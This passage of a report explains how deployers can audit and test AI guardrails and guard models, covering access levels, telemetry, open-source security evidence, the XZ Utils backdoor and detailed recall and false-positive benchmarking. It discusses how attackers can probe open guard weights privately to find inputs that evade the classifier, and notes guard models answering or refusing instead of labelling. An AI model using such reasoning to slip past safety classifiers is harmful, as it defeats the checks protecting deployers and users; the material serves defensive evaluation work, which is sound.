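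This objection applies more to the audit's evidence than to the fixes. LiteLLM's fix for the JWT flaw should protect users of every later version, particularly if the maintainers added a test that fails if the flaw returns. But the audit provides no direct evidence about code written afterwards.

Auditors can update an earlier audit by comparing the new commit with the one they examined and reviewing the differences, which takes much less time than a full audit. AI makes it practical to repeat reviews often. OSS Scanner, for instance, rescans projects for new vulnerabilities and for older ones it missed. How often it does so depends on demand and on how widely used the project is. Reviewing only the changes can miss harmless old code that becomes dangerous when a new feature calls it, so maintainers still need an occasional full audit.

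Fixing the vulnerabilities that audits find is harder than finding them. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Trail of Bits lists 2,055 reported issues in Patch the Planet, and maintainers had accepted patches for 472 of them, or 23%. The rates aren't directly comparable because the programmes count different things, and both will rise as maintainers work through recent reports. But Trail of Bits writes patches as well as reports, which probably helps maintainers fix issues. Scanning more often does little for a project whose maintainers can't keep up with the reports they already have.

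A slower release schedule would help with both problems. If LiteLLM's trial long-term support version receives only security and bug fixes, an audit of it could remain useful for months, and the auditors could check each small update. Deployers are better off with an audited version that changes rarely than with a newer one that no outsider has examined.

### Who pays

Most of an audit's price is the auditors' time. Two auditors working for four weeks at an assumed $15,000 per person per week would cost $120,000, not including the retest. A company with paying customers may be able to afford that, but a volunteer can't.

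A bug bounty is cheaper than an audit because the maintainer pays only for valid reports. In April, LiteLLM offered $500 to $1,500 for high-severity flaws and $1,500 to $3,000 for critical ones. The SQL injection report alone probably justified the programme. But researchers choose where to look, so a bounty leaves no record of which parts of the code they examined.

AI companies now fund some of this work. Projects in Patch the Planet get a free week of an engineer's time, worth about $15,000 at the rate assumed above, and six months of ChatGPT Pro. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software, after $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations. OpenAI and Anthropic both have a commercial incentive to show that their models are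 good at security. That incentive matters little for findings a maintainer can reproduce, but more for the overall success rates the companies publish.

Credits can pay for finding flaws and drafting patches, but not for the hours maintainers spend judging them. *Handling Your First GHSA*, from Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that funds open-source security, notes that the people who handle vulnerability reports are mostly unpaid volunteers. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026), the OpenSSL team says its security inbox grew from about nine to roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month. Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained in May that researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

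Industry groups have responded with at least five initiatives that aim to help maintainers fix vulnerabilities as well as find them. Such programmes will probably concentrate on the most widely used packages, as OSS Scanner does, so a small validator could be critical to one bank but too little used to qualify.

Deployers who rely on such a tool may have to pay for its audit themselves. Several could share the cost, since one public report serves them all, but each has an incentive to wait for the others to pay. Deployers should also budget for repairs. Poireault reports that the security chief of Chainguard, which sells secured open-source components, said banks had used AI to find vulnerabilities they were "not equipped to fix". A deployer in that position will help a small project more by paying a developer to write and test patches than by sending it another list of flaws.

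## What access to source code and model weights adds to an audit

Wiz's researchers could look for flaws in LiteLLM without asking anyone, because the gateway's code is public. With a vendor's hosted detector, they could only have sent it text and read the verdicts. That is enough to answer some audit questions, but others need the code, the model weights or the records of how the maintainer built them.

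### From queries to build records

Suppose a bank runs a guardrail that should block requests for help with fraud, but one written in Polish gets through. The bank asks an auditor to find out why.

An auditor with only query access can measure the problem. The auditor could send 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests in Polish, then the same requests in English, and compare recall and false positive rates. The comparison would not reveal the cause, because different faults can look the same from outside. For example, NeMo Guardrails' old parsing fault looked the same as a "safe" verdict.

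Documentation gives the maintainer's account of which languages the guard model supports, what score triggers a block, and what the software does when a check fails. In version 0.24.0, NVIDIA added an integration with a hosted guardrail from the security vendor F5, and deployers can choose whether an error at F5 blocks the text or lets it through. The same release gave each built-in rail a manifest that lists its dependencies and describes how it handles private data. From documentation alone, the auditor cannot confirm that these descriptions are accurate.

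Source code can show the auditor whether the software cuts off long messages before checking them, or skips the check for some kinds of request. But the auditor can't tell from the code why a guard model labelled a Polish sentence as safe, because that depends on the weights.

With the weights, the auditor can run the guard model separately from the rest of the guardrail and see the exact score it gives a request. If the model blocks at 0.50 and a harmful request got through with a score of 0.48, the bank may be able to fix the problem by lowering the threshold. If the score was 0.02, the model failed to detect the harm, and a threshold low enough to catch the request would probably block many requests from ordinary customers. The auditor can also repeat the test on the same weights a year later, which may be impossible with a hosted detector that the vendor has since updated.

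An auditor who has the training data and evaluation sets might find that the model saw very little Polish, or that the Polish examples were badly labelled. The auditor can also check whether the maintainer tested the model on prompts it had trained on, which would make the published recall too high. Build records connect this material to the files that the bank runs, and without them the auditor may have studied the wrong version.

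Auditors often describe access by colour, but they don't all define the colours the same way. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "black-box" for queries alone, "grey-box" for a limited view of a model's inner workings, and "white-box" for full access to the weights. It calls access to documentation, source code and training data "outside-the-box". In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" means having the logs, prompts and configuration but not the weights. A bank that runs an open-source gateway with a closed detector would have grey-box access in the second sense, even though it can't see inside the detector. An audit report should therefore list what the auditors received.

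### Why queries may not be enough

In early 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models relied mainly on queries, as far as the public knew. Casper and colleagues argued that such audits were not rigorous enough. An AI system can receive so many different inputs that auditors have to guess which to try, and they may miss rare failures. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can prove that a system has no failures. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

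Casper and colleagues also point out that auditors with only query access can't study input and output filters separately from the model. If the bank's assistant refuses a harmful request, the refusal may have come from the guardrail or from the model behind it. If it came from the model, the bank could lose that protection when it switches to another model, even if the guardrail stays the same.

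With the weights, auditors can use the model's internal calculations to search for failures much more efficiently, and to look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If auditors cannot tell from the chatbot's internal state whether a user has said they are liberal or conservative, that is stronger evidence against such bias than any number of sample conversations. An auditor could test a guard model in the same way for bias against a group of customers, although the methods are still imperfect.

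In 2021, while lobbying on the EU AI Act, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It has some merit for average performance, because a guard model gives one of a few labels and an auditor can estimate its recall well from a few hundred representative prompts. Casper and colleagues' case for access is much stronger for rare failures, deliberate attacks and finding out why a check failed.

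Auditors need to test the running system even if they have full access to everything else. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the results come from the system people use. An auditor with only LiteLLM's code, for example, couldn't tell whether a particular bank had set the guardrails to run on every request.

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) compared audit reports based on a model's outward behaviour with reports that drew on its internals. The behaviour-based reports cited 3.87 pieces of evidence on average, and the reports that drew on internals cited 10.13. But when the researchers shuffled the internal evidence so that it no longer matched the case, the reports still cited 9.65 pieces. A buyer therefore shouldn't judge an audit report by the amount of technical detail alone.

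### Deeper access to closed systems

Vendors of closed detectors worry that auditors could leak their weights or reveal weaknesses to attackers. They can still offer more than queries. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list the options for the developers of large models, and several of them suit guardrails:

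| Access | What the vendor provides |
|---|---|
| Black-box | A way to switch the safety classifiers off and compare the results |
| Grey-box | The classifier's verdict on each prompt and answer |
| White-box | The classifier itself, for separate testing |
| Further information | Thresholds, accuracy figures, and the prompts used in safety training |

A vendor can give auditors access without handing over the files. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then send them to the vendor's servers and get back only the results. Auditors could also work at the vendor's offices under a confidentiality agreement. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes on-site work as preferable but unfeasible for now. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that keeps both sides' data private,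 but Charnock and colleagues note that this still requires all the parties to be online at once.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) proposes a newer method that would let many auditors check a vendor's statistics with few model evaluations each. The parties publicly choose a sample of about 1/g² examples, where g is the size of error they want to detect. The vendor runs the model on all of them once and publishes the result, which each later auditor can verify with about 1/g evaluations. To detect an error of one percentage point in a detector's claimed recall, the vendor would run about 10,000 examples and each auditor about 100, ignoring constant factors. The method can't show that the sample resembles a particular bank's traffic.

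These arrangements all need the vendor's cooperation. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that when audits use private information, AI developers can strongly influence when they happen, what they cover and what is published. They propose four levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't feasible yet. With an open-source guardrail, the bank can choose its own auditor, and the maintainer can't limit what the auditor reads or publishes.

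### NeMo Guardrails' usage reports

Access to source code doesn't settle every question, as the usage reports in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails show. NVIDIA has documented these reports since version 0.22.0, released in May 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Telemetry*, the library sends the company a report when an application starts its guardrails and another every ten minutes. Each report includes the installation's software versions, operating system, model providers, number of rails and built-in features in use, such as jailbreak detection.

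A deployer can verify some of NVIDIA's statements about these reports by reading the code, but has to trust NVIDIA on others:

| Statement | What the code can confirm | What depends on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reports contain no prompts, model names or API keys | All of it, for the version examined | Nothing |
| Each process gets a new random session number | The library creates the number and doesn't store it for reuse | Whether NVIDIA links sessions in some other way |
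| Reports contain no IP addresses | The library doesn't put one in | Whether the receiving server records the sender's address |
| NVIDIA shares only cleaned and aggregated data | Nothing | All of it |

The statement about IP addresses is true but could mislead. Every web request reveals the sender's address (or that of its proxy) to the server. Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection* discloses this about a similar feature in the company's training library. If NVIDIA kept the addresses, it could work out which checks protect which company's systems. There is no evidence that it does, but an auditor can't rule it out from the published code.

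The library also tries to save a copy of each report on the user's machine before sending it. The copy leaves out the outer wrapper that NVIDIA's server receives, and if the library can't write the file, it sends the report anyway. NVIDIA's reference page for the code, *nemoguardrails.telemetry*, describes the wrapper and shows that users can change the address the reports go to. An auditor could therefore send the reports to a test server and read everything that arrives.

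An auditor who watched the network without reading the code could wrongly conclude that the library never sends reports. The library doesn't send them from most automated build systems, because NVIDIA wants to count only real deployments, so an auditor who ran it in such a system would see none.

Deployers can turn off usage reports by setting `NEMO_GUARDRAILS_NO_USAGE_STATS=1` before the library starts. Setting it later doesn't stop the reports sent every ten minutes. The setting also doesn't affect what a hosted model provider collects, according to NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Privacy*.

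### Whether many readers make code safer

Eric Raymond's classic argument for open source is that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Elias Levy, a critic, replied, "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?" *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) quotes both and compares 17 widely used open and closed programs. It found no significant difference in how vulnerabilities came to light or how vendors patched them. A new vulnerability was published about every 41 days for both Apache, an open-source web server, and Microsoft's closed competitor. Vulnerabilities were published more often for the open-source Firefox browser than for Internet Explorer, but less often for OpenOffice than for Microsoft Office. Such counts are a rough guide at best, because they also depend on a program's size and on how many people are looking for flaws.

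Other researchers have measured how long vulnerabilities survive. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, studied 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects and found an average lifetime of about four years. It was about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, although much of the internet relies on OpenSSL for encryption. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so the share of vulnerabilities still undiscovered after t years is:

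share remaining = e^(−t/4)

If this held for a guardrail tool, about 47% of the vulnerabilities in its first version would still be undiscovered after three years. That estimate may be too high now that AI models can search code so quickly, but it counts only vulnerabilities that were eventually found.

There is much less evidence about closed software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) analysed 207 vulnerabilities that a private research group had found and kept secret, including 123 in closed software and 74 in open. They stayed unknown to the public for an average of 6.9 years. No characteristic of a vulnerability significantly predicted how long it lasted, but Ablon thought the data were probably too limited to reveal such a pattern.

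It is also unclear whether open-source code is improving. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) reports that vulnerabilities now last longer even though communities may be more active. Alexopoulos and colleagues found the same trend and attributed it partly to the code getting older, since an old program can contain old flaws, so longer-lasting vulnerabilities do not necessarily mean that security is getting worse. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues found that both projects became less vulnerable over the years, although their developers were not necessarily writing more secure new code. If repeated review of old code explains the improvement, a guardrail project that changes every day will benefit less.

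Publishing code allows people to inspect it, but overall these studies don't show that publication alone makes it safer. A deployer still has to find out whether anyone competent has inspected it. AI has made inspection much easier, but only for those who can see the code.

### The XZ Utils back door

Both sides of this debate cite XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. An attacker calling himself Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project for about two years and became a maintainer alongside an overworked volunteer. In February 2024, he released a version with a hidden back door that could have let him take over servers through SSH, the standard remote login service. Part of the malicious code was in the release archive but not in the public repository, so someone who read only the repository would have missed that part.

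Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door by investigating slow logins, not through routine code review. Logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to XZ Utils. He published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the malicious release and before it had reached most stable versions of Linux.

The XZ Utils case supports critics of the many-readers argument on prevention, because a tool on millions of machines depended on one tired volunteer and the extra code was found by luck. Defenders have a better case on investigation, since Freund didn't work on XZ Utils and needed nobody's permission to investigate. With a closed tool, he could have reported slow logins to the vendor and waited, or tried to analyse the program without its source. The case also supports giving auditors the build records, because comparing the archive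 with the repository would have exposed the extra code.

### What attackers gain

Attackers can also read a public guardrail's rules and test its weights. They can prepare attacks on their own computers, where no deployer will see the failed attempts. Keeping a model closed is only a partial defence. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 came from work on open ones. A vendor that builds a closed detector from a public model may therefore be less protected than it thinks. Casper and colleagues don't measure how much publishing a guard model's weights helps attackers.

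Supporters of openness often reply that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This works very well in cryptography because a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try, and the owner of a leaked key can replace it in seconds.

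Unlike an encryption system, a guard model has no secret key to protect it when its workings are public. It is a statistical classifier that makes some mistakes, and anyone with the weights can look for them. Suppose that each of an attacker's attempts has an independent 1% chance of getting past it. An attacker who can try 300 times in private has a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then send only that one. If the guard model is closed and the service suspends an account after ten attempts, the chance is about 10% per account. Retraining the model may remove the mistakes that attackers have found, but it takes much longer than changing a key, and the new model will have its own mistakes.

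Secrecy has some value for a guard model, mainly because it slows attackers and forces them to make attempts that the deployer can detect. But a deployer shouldn't rely on secrecy, because weights can leak and a patient attacker can open many accounts. A bank that uses an open guard model can keep its own rules and thresholds private, add a second, different check, and limit what the assistant can do if a harmful request gets through. The bank can also train the model further on its own examples and keep the result private, though some attacks prepared on the public version will probably still work.

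## Testing whether a guardrail still catches what it should

When a bank retrains a guard model on its own examples, verifying the new file's hash and scanning its dependencies won't show whether the model still stops requests for help with fraud. To find out, the bank has to run the guardrail on items whose correct verdict it already knows, count the mistakes, and repeat the test whenever something relevant changes.

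### Recall, precision and rare harm

A harmful item that the guardrail flags is a true positive, and one that it misses is a false negative. A harmless item that it flags is a false positive, and one that it allows is a true negative. The main measures come from these four counts:

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

false positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives)

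precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Unlike recall and the false positive rate, it depends heavily on how common harmful items are (the base rate).

Suppose the bank's assistant receives 1,000,000 requests a month, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the guardrail has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It catches 900 harmful requests and misses 100. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 9,990. Precision is 900 ÷ 10,890, or about 8%, so roughly eleven of every twelve flagged requests are harmless. At one minute per flagged request, review would take about 180 hours a month.

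On a test set that is half harmful, the same guardrail would have a precision of 99%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would be 0.94 on that test but 0.15 on the bank's traffic. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even less useful here, because software that never flagged anything would score about 99.9% on the bank's traffic, higher than the guardrail's 99.0%.

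Most guardrails let the deployer accept more false alarms in return for higher recall. Qwen3Guard, an open guard model from Alibaba, labels each item safe, controversial or unsafe. *BELLS-O*, a guardrail benchmark by Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), found that the larger version it tested caught 94.9% of harmful requests when "controversial" counted as harmful, and 82.3% when it didn't. Even the stricter setting flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, so the test couldn't show how many more false alarms come with the extra recall.

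### A test set for one deployment

The bank should start with its own policy, because a general benchmark may define harm differently. For *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150 policy documents from eight fields, including finance and law, and used a language model to extract over 1,000 rules. For each rule, they generated items that break it and harmless items on the same topic. The bank can write similar pairs on a smaller scale. A guardrail that reacts only to the topic will get one item in each pair wrong. For example, if a rule forbids helping customers hide where money came from, the harmful item can ask how to hide it, and the harmless one can ask which documents the bank accepts as proof of its source.

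Each language needs its own test cases, preferably written by people who live in the same place as the customers. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of moderation in Taiwan, points out that researchers usually test multilingual guard models by language and ignore regional differences. A guard model that does well on Chinese in general may still miss an insult or a scam specific to Taiwan.

Harmless test cases should come from ordinary traffic, because clean examples make a guardrail look better than it is. *PGuard* (2026) reports a test by the guard model's developers on real harmless traffic, in which versions of the model blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of queries on average and both versions of Qwen3Guard in the comparison blocked more. At a million harmless requests a month, a 4% false positive rate would block about 40,000 of them. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are harder to classify. In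 *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), 26% of 100 such requests went unanswered with a guard model in place, compared with 8% when the chatbot had no effective filter.

A random sample of the bank's traffic will contain almost no harmful requests, so the bank has to collect them from past incidents and customer complaints and have staff write new ones. It should then divide all the cases into two groups, use one to choose rules and thresholds, and keep the other for the final test. If the team adjusts the threshold after seeing the final results, those cases are no longer held out and the bank needs new ones.

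### How many cases are enough

With n independent harmful cases and a measured recall r, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) ÷ n)

A recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points when measured on 100 harmful test cases, and about 2 points on 1,000. A bank that wants a separate recall figure for each language therefore needs several hundred harmful cases in each.

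The formula doesn't work when the guardrail makes no mistakes in the test, because the margin comes out as zero. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n tests with no failures. A guardrail that raises no false alarms in 300 harmless cases could therefore still have a false positive rate of 1%, the rate that produced 9,990 false alarms in the example. (Waibl and colleagues give 1.3% because they use a two-sided interval.) To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the bank would need about 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

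Near-copies add much less information than new cases. One of the attack datasets that Waibl and colleagues used contains 8,233 harmful prompts, all variations on ten requests. They estimate that the dataset provides only about as much information as 155 independent prompts because its prompts are so similar. A bank that asks a language model for thousands of rewordings will have the same problem.

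### Contamination, disputed labels and developers' own tests

If a model has seen the test items in training, which is called contamination, its score will be too high. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, notes that researchers can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but can't undo it, so its developers keep the test items private. The problem may be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found general-purpose models that could reproduce whole benchmark questions and answers before any fine-tuning. Developers often build guard models from general-purpose models, so a guard model could have seen a public test even if its own developer never trained it on that test.

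*GuardNet* (2026) reports an extreme case. A detector from Protect AI, the company behind LLM Guard, had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test set that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on a set that was new to it. The detector may have memorised the public data. The two sets may also test different tasks, since a tool that looks for prompt injection can reasonably ignore a harmful request that contains none. *GuardNet* also promotes a competing detector, which is a reason to treat the result with caution.

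People also disagree about which items are harmful. Two people should label each case independently and settle their differences by making the policy clearer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) reports close agreement on 145 new prompts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Agreement is harder to reach on everyday rudeness. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) compared labels for Bluesky posts and found that models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. If the bank's staff disagree about 5% of the cases, a two-point difference between guardrails may reflect who labelled the cases.

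A developer's own benchmark is weak evidence even if the developer is honest. The developer decides what counts as harmful, often trains the model on similar data, and knows its own settings better than its competitors'. *ExpGuard* (2026) introduced a guard model for finance, medicine and law, along with a test for it. The model scored 94.1% on the test's financial prompts, while OpenAI's moderation service scored near zero. General moderation services mostly check for content such as hate and violence, so the comparison confirms that the bank needs a specialised check but is weak evidence that *ExpGuard* is the best one.

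Independent testers can favour a model by accident. In Waibl and colleagues' first run, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of harmful requests, well ahead of the others, but a model built on one of Mistral's had written some of the test prompts. After another model reworded those prompts, its score fell to 94%. Deployers who use a model to generate test cases should therefore choose one unrelated to the guard models they are comparing.

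### Independent comparisons

*BELLS-O* is the broadest of the recent comparisons, with 33 systems from 17 developers. None of its authors works for a guardrail vendor. For the main test of requests, they ran 24 systems on 1,100 harmful and 300 clearly harmless prompts, usually five times. Some of the harmful prompts came from public datasets, and the team wrote others by hand:

| System | Type | Recall | False positive rate | Recall on hand-written prompts | Recall on public prompts |
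|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Open guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% | 91.0% | 97.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open general model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 88.9% | 98.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Open guard model | 93.1% | 0.3% | 87.0% | 96.0% |
| Lakera Guard, default policy | Hosted service | 89.6% | 20.3% | 82.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed general model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
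| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | Open guard model | 87.6% | 0.1% | 78.9% | 91.5% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Hosted service | 74.1% | 2.3% | 62.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Open guard model | 70.4% | 2.0% | 52.0% | 80.6% |
| Azure text analysis (one run) | Hosted service | 52.9% | 1.7% | 48.0% | 54.0% |

The best open guard models did at least as well as the hosted services. All 24 systems had lower recall on the hand-written prompts than on the public ones, and for Llama Guard 4 the gap was 29 points. Contamination could explain part of this, but the hand-written prompts may be harder. They also leave out harm to children, one of the easiest categories for most systems.

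The averages don't show weaknesses that would matter to the bank. Nemotron Safety Guard caught 87.6% of harmful requests overall but only 61.2% in the category that covers scams and fraud. OpenAI's moderation service caught 38.0% in that category.

The ranking changed under deliberate attack. On attempts to get round a model's safety rules, Lakera Guard had the highest recall, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the same style. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the attempts and flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests. On prompt injection, the open detector PIGuard caught 92.1% with a false positive rate of 0.3%, and Lakera Guard caught 95.6% with a rate of 14.4%. The false positive rates depend on the labelling, because Waibl and colleagues count a harmless question as harmless even if it is worded like an attack. A bank that wants to block all such requests might find Lakera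 Guard's 81.9% acceptable.

The earlier comparison by Young tested ten open guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 145 were new. Qwen3Guard 8B was correct on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects contamination but says the study can't prove it. The new prompts also hid harmful aims behind plausible professional reasons. The same model caught 91.0% of the hand-written prompts in *BELLS-O*, which were direct, so the disguise probably explains more of the fall than the novelty does.

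Some of the other gaps Young reports result from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the new ones were, and a guard model that allows nearly everything will be right about the harmless ones. Young reports that Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%. But Young's totals imply that its recall, the share of harmful prompts it caught, hardly fell: it was about 21% to 22% on the public prompts and 19% to 27% on the new ones. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard's recall did drop, from about 90% to between 29% and 36%. Deployers should compare recall rather than accuracy when the mix of harmful and harmless prompts differs between tests.

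Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails on the items they built from written policies. Some of the team work at Virtue AI, which has its own guard model, but that model wasn't among the 19. In finance, the open model Granite Guardian 3B caught 86.0% of harmful items and Amazon's Bedrock guardrail caught 53.0%. OpenAI's newer moderation service caught 9.1%, and Microsoft's Azure service caught none. As with *ExpGuard*, the low scores probably reflect what those services are built to detect more than how well they detect it.

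Results for one guard model can also differ widely between tests. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models on the prompts, reasoning and answers of reasoning models, and found that Google's ShieldGemma models flagged far too much harmless content. In *BELLS-O*, the smaller ShieldGemma flagged no harmless requests and caught only 18.3% of harmful ones. Its settings probably matter too, because Young found that its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% when only the instructions around the prompt changed.

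General conclusions can also change quickly. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) found that asking a general model whether a question was harmful worked much better than using specialised guardrails. A year later, Waibl and colleagues, including Mariaccia, found no significant difference between the best of each kind on ordinary harmful requests.

A deployer can use these comparisons to choose three or four candidates and then run its own test. *BELLS O*, a project page from the French safety centre CeSIA, offers an open test framework with connectors for both local and hosted guardrails. Its public leaderboard weights recall, false positives, speed and cost equally by default, but a bank will probably want to change those weights.

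### Testing an upgrade

A newer version of a guard model can be worse at the deployer's task. In Kang and colleagues' finance test, recall was 82.8% for Llama Guard 2, 49.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 60.6% for Llama Guard 4. But recall alone is misleading here. If the finance items were half harmful and half harmless, as the researchers intended, the published F1 scores imply that Llama Guard 2 also flagged about three quarters of the harmless items. An upgrade test therefore has to include both harmful and harmless items.

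The old and new versions should judge the same items with the settings that the deployer will actually use. Items on which the versions agree can't show which is better, so the comparison depends on the others. Suppose the bank has 1,000 harmful cases. The new version misses 30 that the old one caught and catches 12 that the old one missed. McNemar's test uses only these two numbers, b and c:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (30 − 12)² ÷ (30 + 12) = 324 ÷ 42 ≈ 7.7

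If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this uneven would occur in about 0.5% of such tests (0.9% with the usual correction for small counts). The new version is very probably worse on cases like these. Its recall is 1.8 points lower, with a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 3.1 points.

The bank should still read the 30 newly missed cases before it decides. If they are mild insults, it might accept the upgrade to get fewer false alarms. If most are fraud requests in Polish, it should reject the upgrade or add a separate check for them. It should also run the same test on the harmless cases, where b is the number of new false alarms and c is the number of corrected ones.

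The new version may be worse even if the difference isn't statistically significant. With 10 new misses and 4 new catches, χ² is about 2.6, and a split at least this uneven would happen by chance in roughly 11% of tests. The bank can collect more cases, or it can decide in advance how large a loss in detection it will tolerate and check whether the confidence interval rules out a larger one. Rerunning the same cases helps much less. In *BELLS-O*, every system's accuracy on harmful and harmless content varied by less than one point between runs.

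When ten languages or categories are tested separately, one of them may well look significant by chance. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of ten tests would need a p-value below 0.5%.

### When to test again

| Change | Why it matters | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The new model makes different mistakes | The full set, paired with the old version |
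| New rules or thresholds | Qwen3Guard's strict setting changed its recall by 12.6 points | The full set, with extra attention to harmless items |
| New underlying model | Its answers may look different, and it may refuse fewer harmful requests by itself | Output checks, and the whole assistant with the guardrail on and off |
| Changed dependency or software setting | The guardrail may read the guard model's replies differently | A few hundred known cases, including unreadable replies |
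| New traffic | The old cases may no longer resemble what users send | New cases for the new language, country or product |

Dependency changes are easy to overlook because the guard model stays the same. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run from about six months earlier and found that the measured recall of ThinkGuard, an open guard model, had risen by 9.0 points on requests and 9.5 on answers. They attribute the rise to changes in how their software interpreted the model's replies. A routine update to a deployer's framework could make the same kind of change, and could either raise or lower recall.

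Hosted detectors can change without any action by the deployer. Over the same six months, Lakera Guard's recall on answers rose by 7.8 points, while its false positive rate on requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%. Waibl and colleagues think a vendor update is the most likely cause. GPT-5.2's recall on requests fell by 4.3 points for reasons they couldn't identify, although they had specified an exact model version. Deployers should test hosted detectors on a schedule, perhaps monthly, as well as after announced changes.

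### Checks in live use

A test set can't contain everything that users will send, so the deployer also has to check real traffic. Flagged items don't show what the guardrail missed, so somebody has to review a sample of the items it allowed.

A simple random sample finds few harmful requests when harm is rare. In the earlier example, the guardrail allowed 989,110 requests, of which 100 were harmful. A reviewer who read 3,000 at random would probably find none. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the allowed requests, or about 989, could still be harmful. Recall could therefore be as low as 48%, even though the reviewer found nothing harmful.

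The deployer can find more missed harmful items with the same effort by concentrating on likely mistakes, such as requests with scores just below the threshold, conversations that led to complaints, and items that a second, different detector flags. Suppose the second detector flags 5,000 of the allowed requests, and reviewers read 500 of those at random and find 8 harmful ones. The deployer can estimate that the guardrail missed about 80 in that group. It should still read a small random sample of the allowed requests that the second detector didn't flag, because the two detectors may share a weakness. Any harmful item that reviewers find should go into the test set.

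If privacy rules restrict who can read live conversations, the deployer can remove personal details before the review or limit it to a few authorised staff. *CorrectGuard* (2026) proposes "eyes-off" estimates of how often a closed guardrail is correct, but the deployer would need to compare them with some human labels before relying on them.

Simple counts can reveal sudden faults without anyone reading a conversation. The deployer should track the share of requests that the guardrail flags, by language and product, and investigate sharp changes. It can also send a few known harmful requests through the live system every hour. If one gets through, the guardrail may not be running.

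The deployer also needs to know what happens when the guardrail gives no usable verdict. The software can block the item (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). In *BELLS-O*, Waibl and colleagues found that the open general model gpt-oss-20b gave no readable verdict on 19.7% of requests, often because it wrote a refusal instead of the required label. They excluded those requests when calculating its recall of 61.9%. If all the excluded requests were harmful, recall would be about 46% for a system that fails open and 71% for one that fails closed.

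Guard models can also answer a request instead of judging it. Young found that Nemotron Safety Guard did this in 13.6% of its responses. Waibl and colleagues gave guard models their input in the intended format and got a readable verdict from the same model on every request. Young's input format may have caused the problem, and a deployer could make the same mistake when connecting a guard model to its own software.

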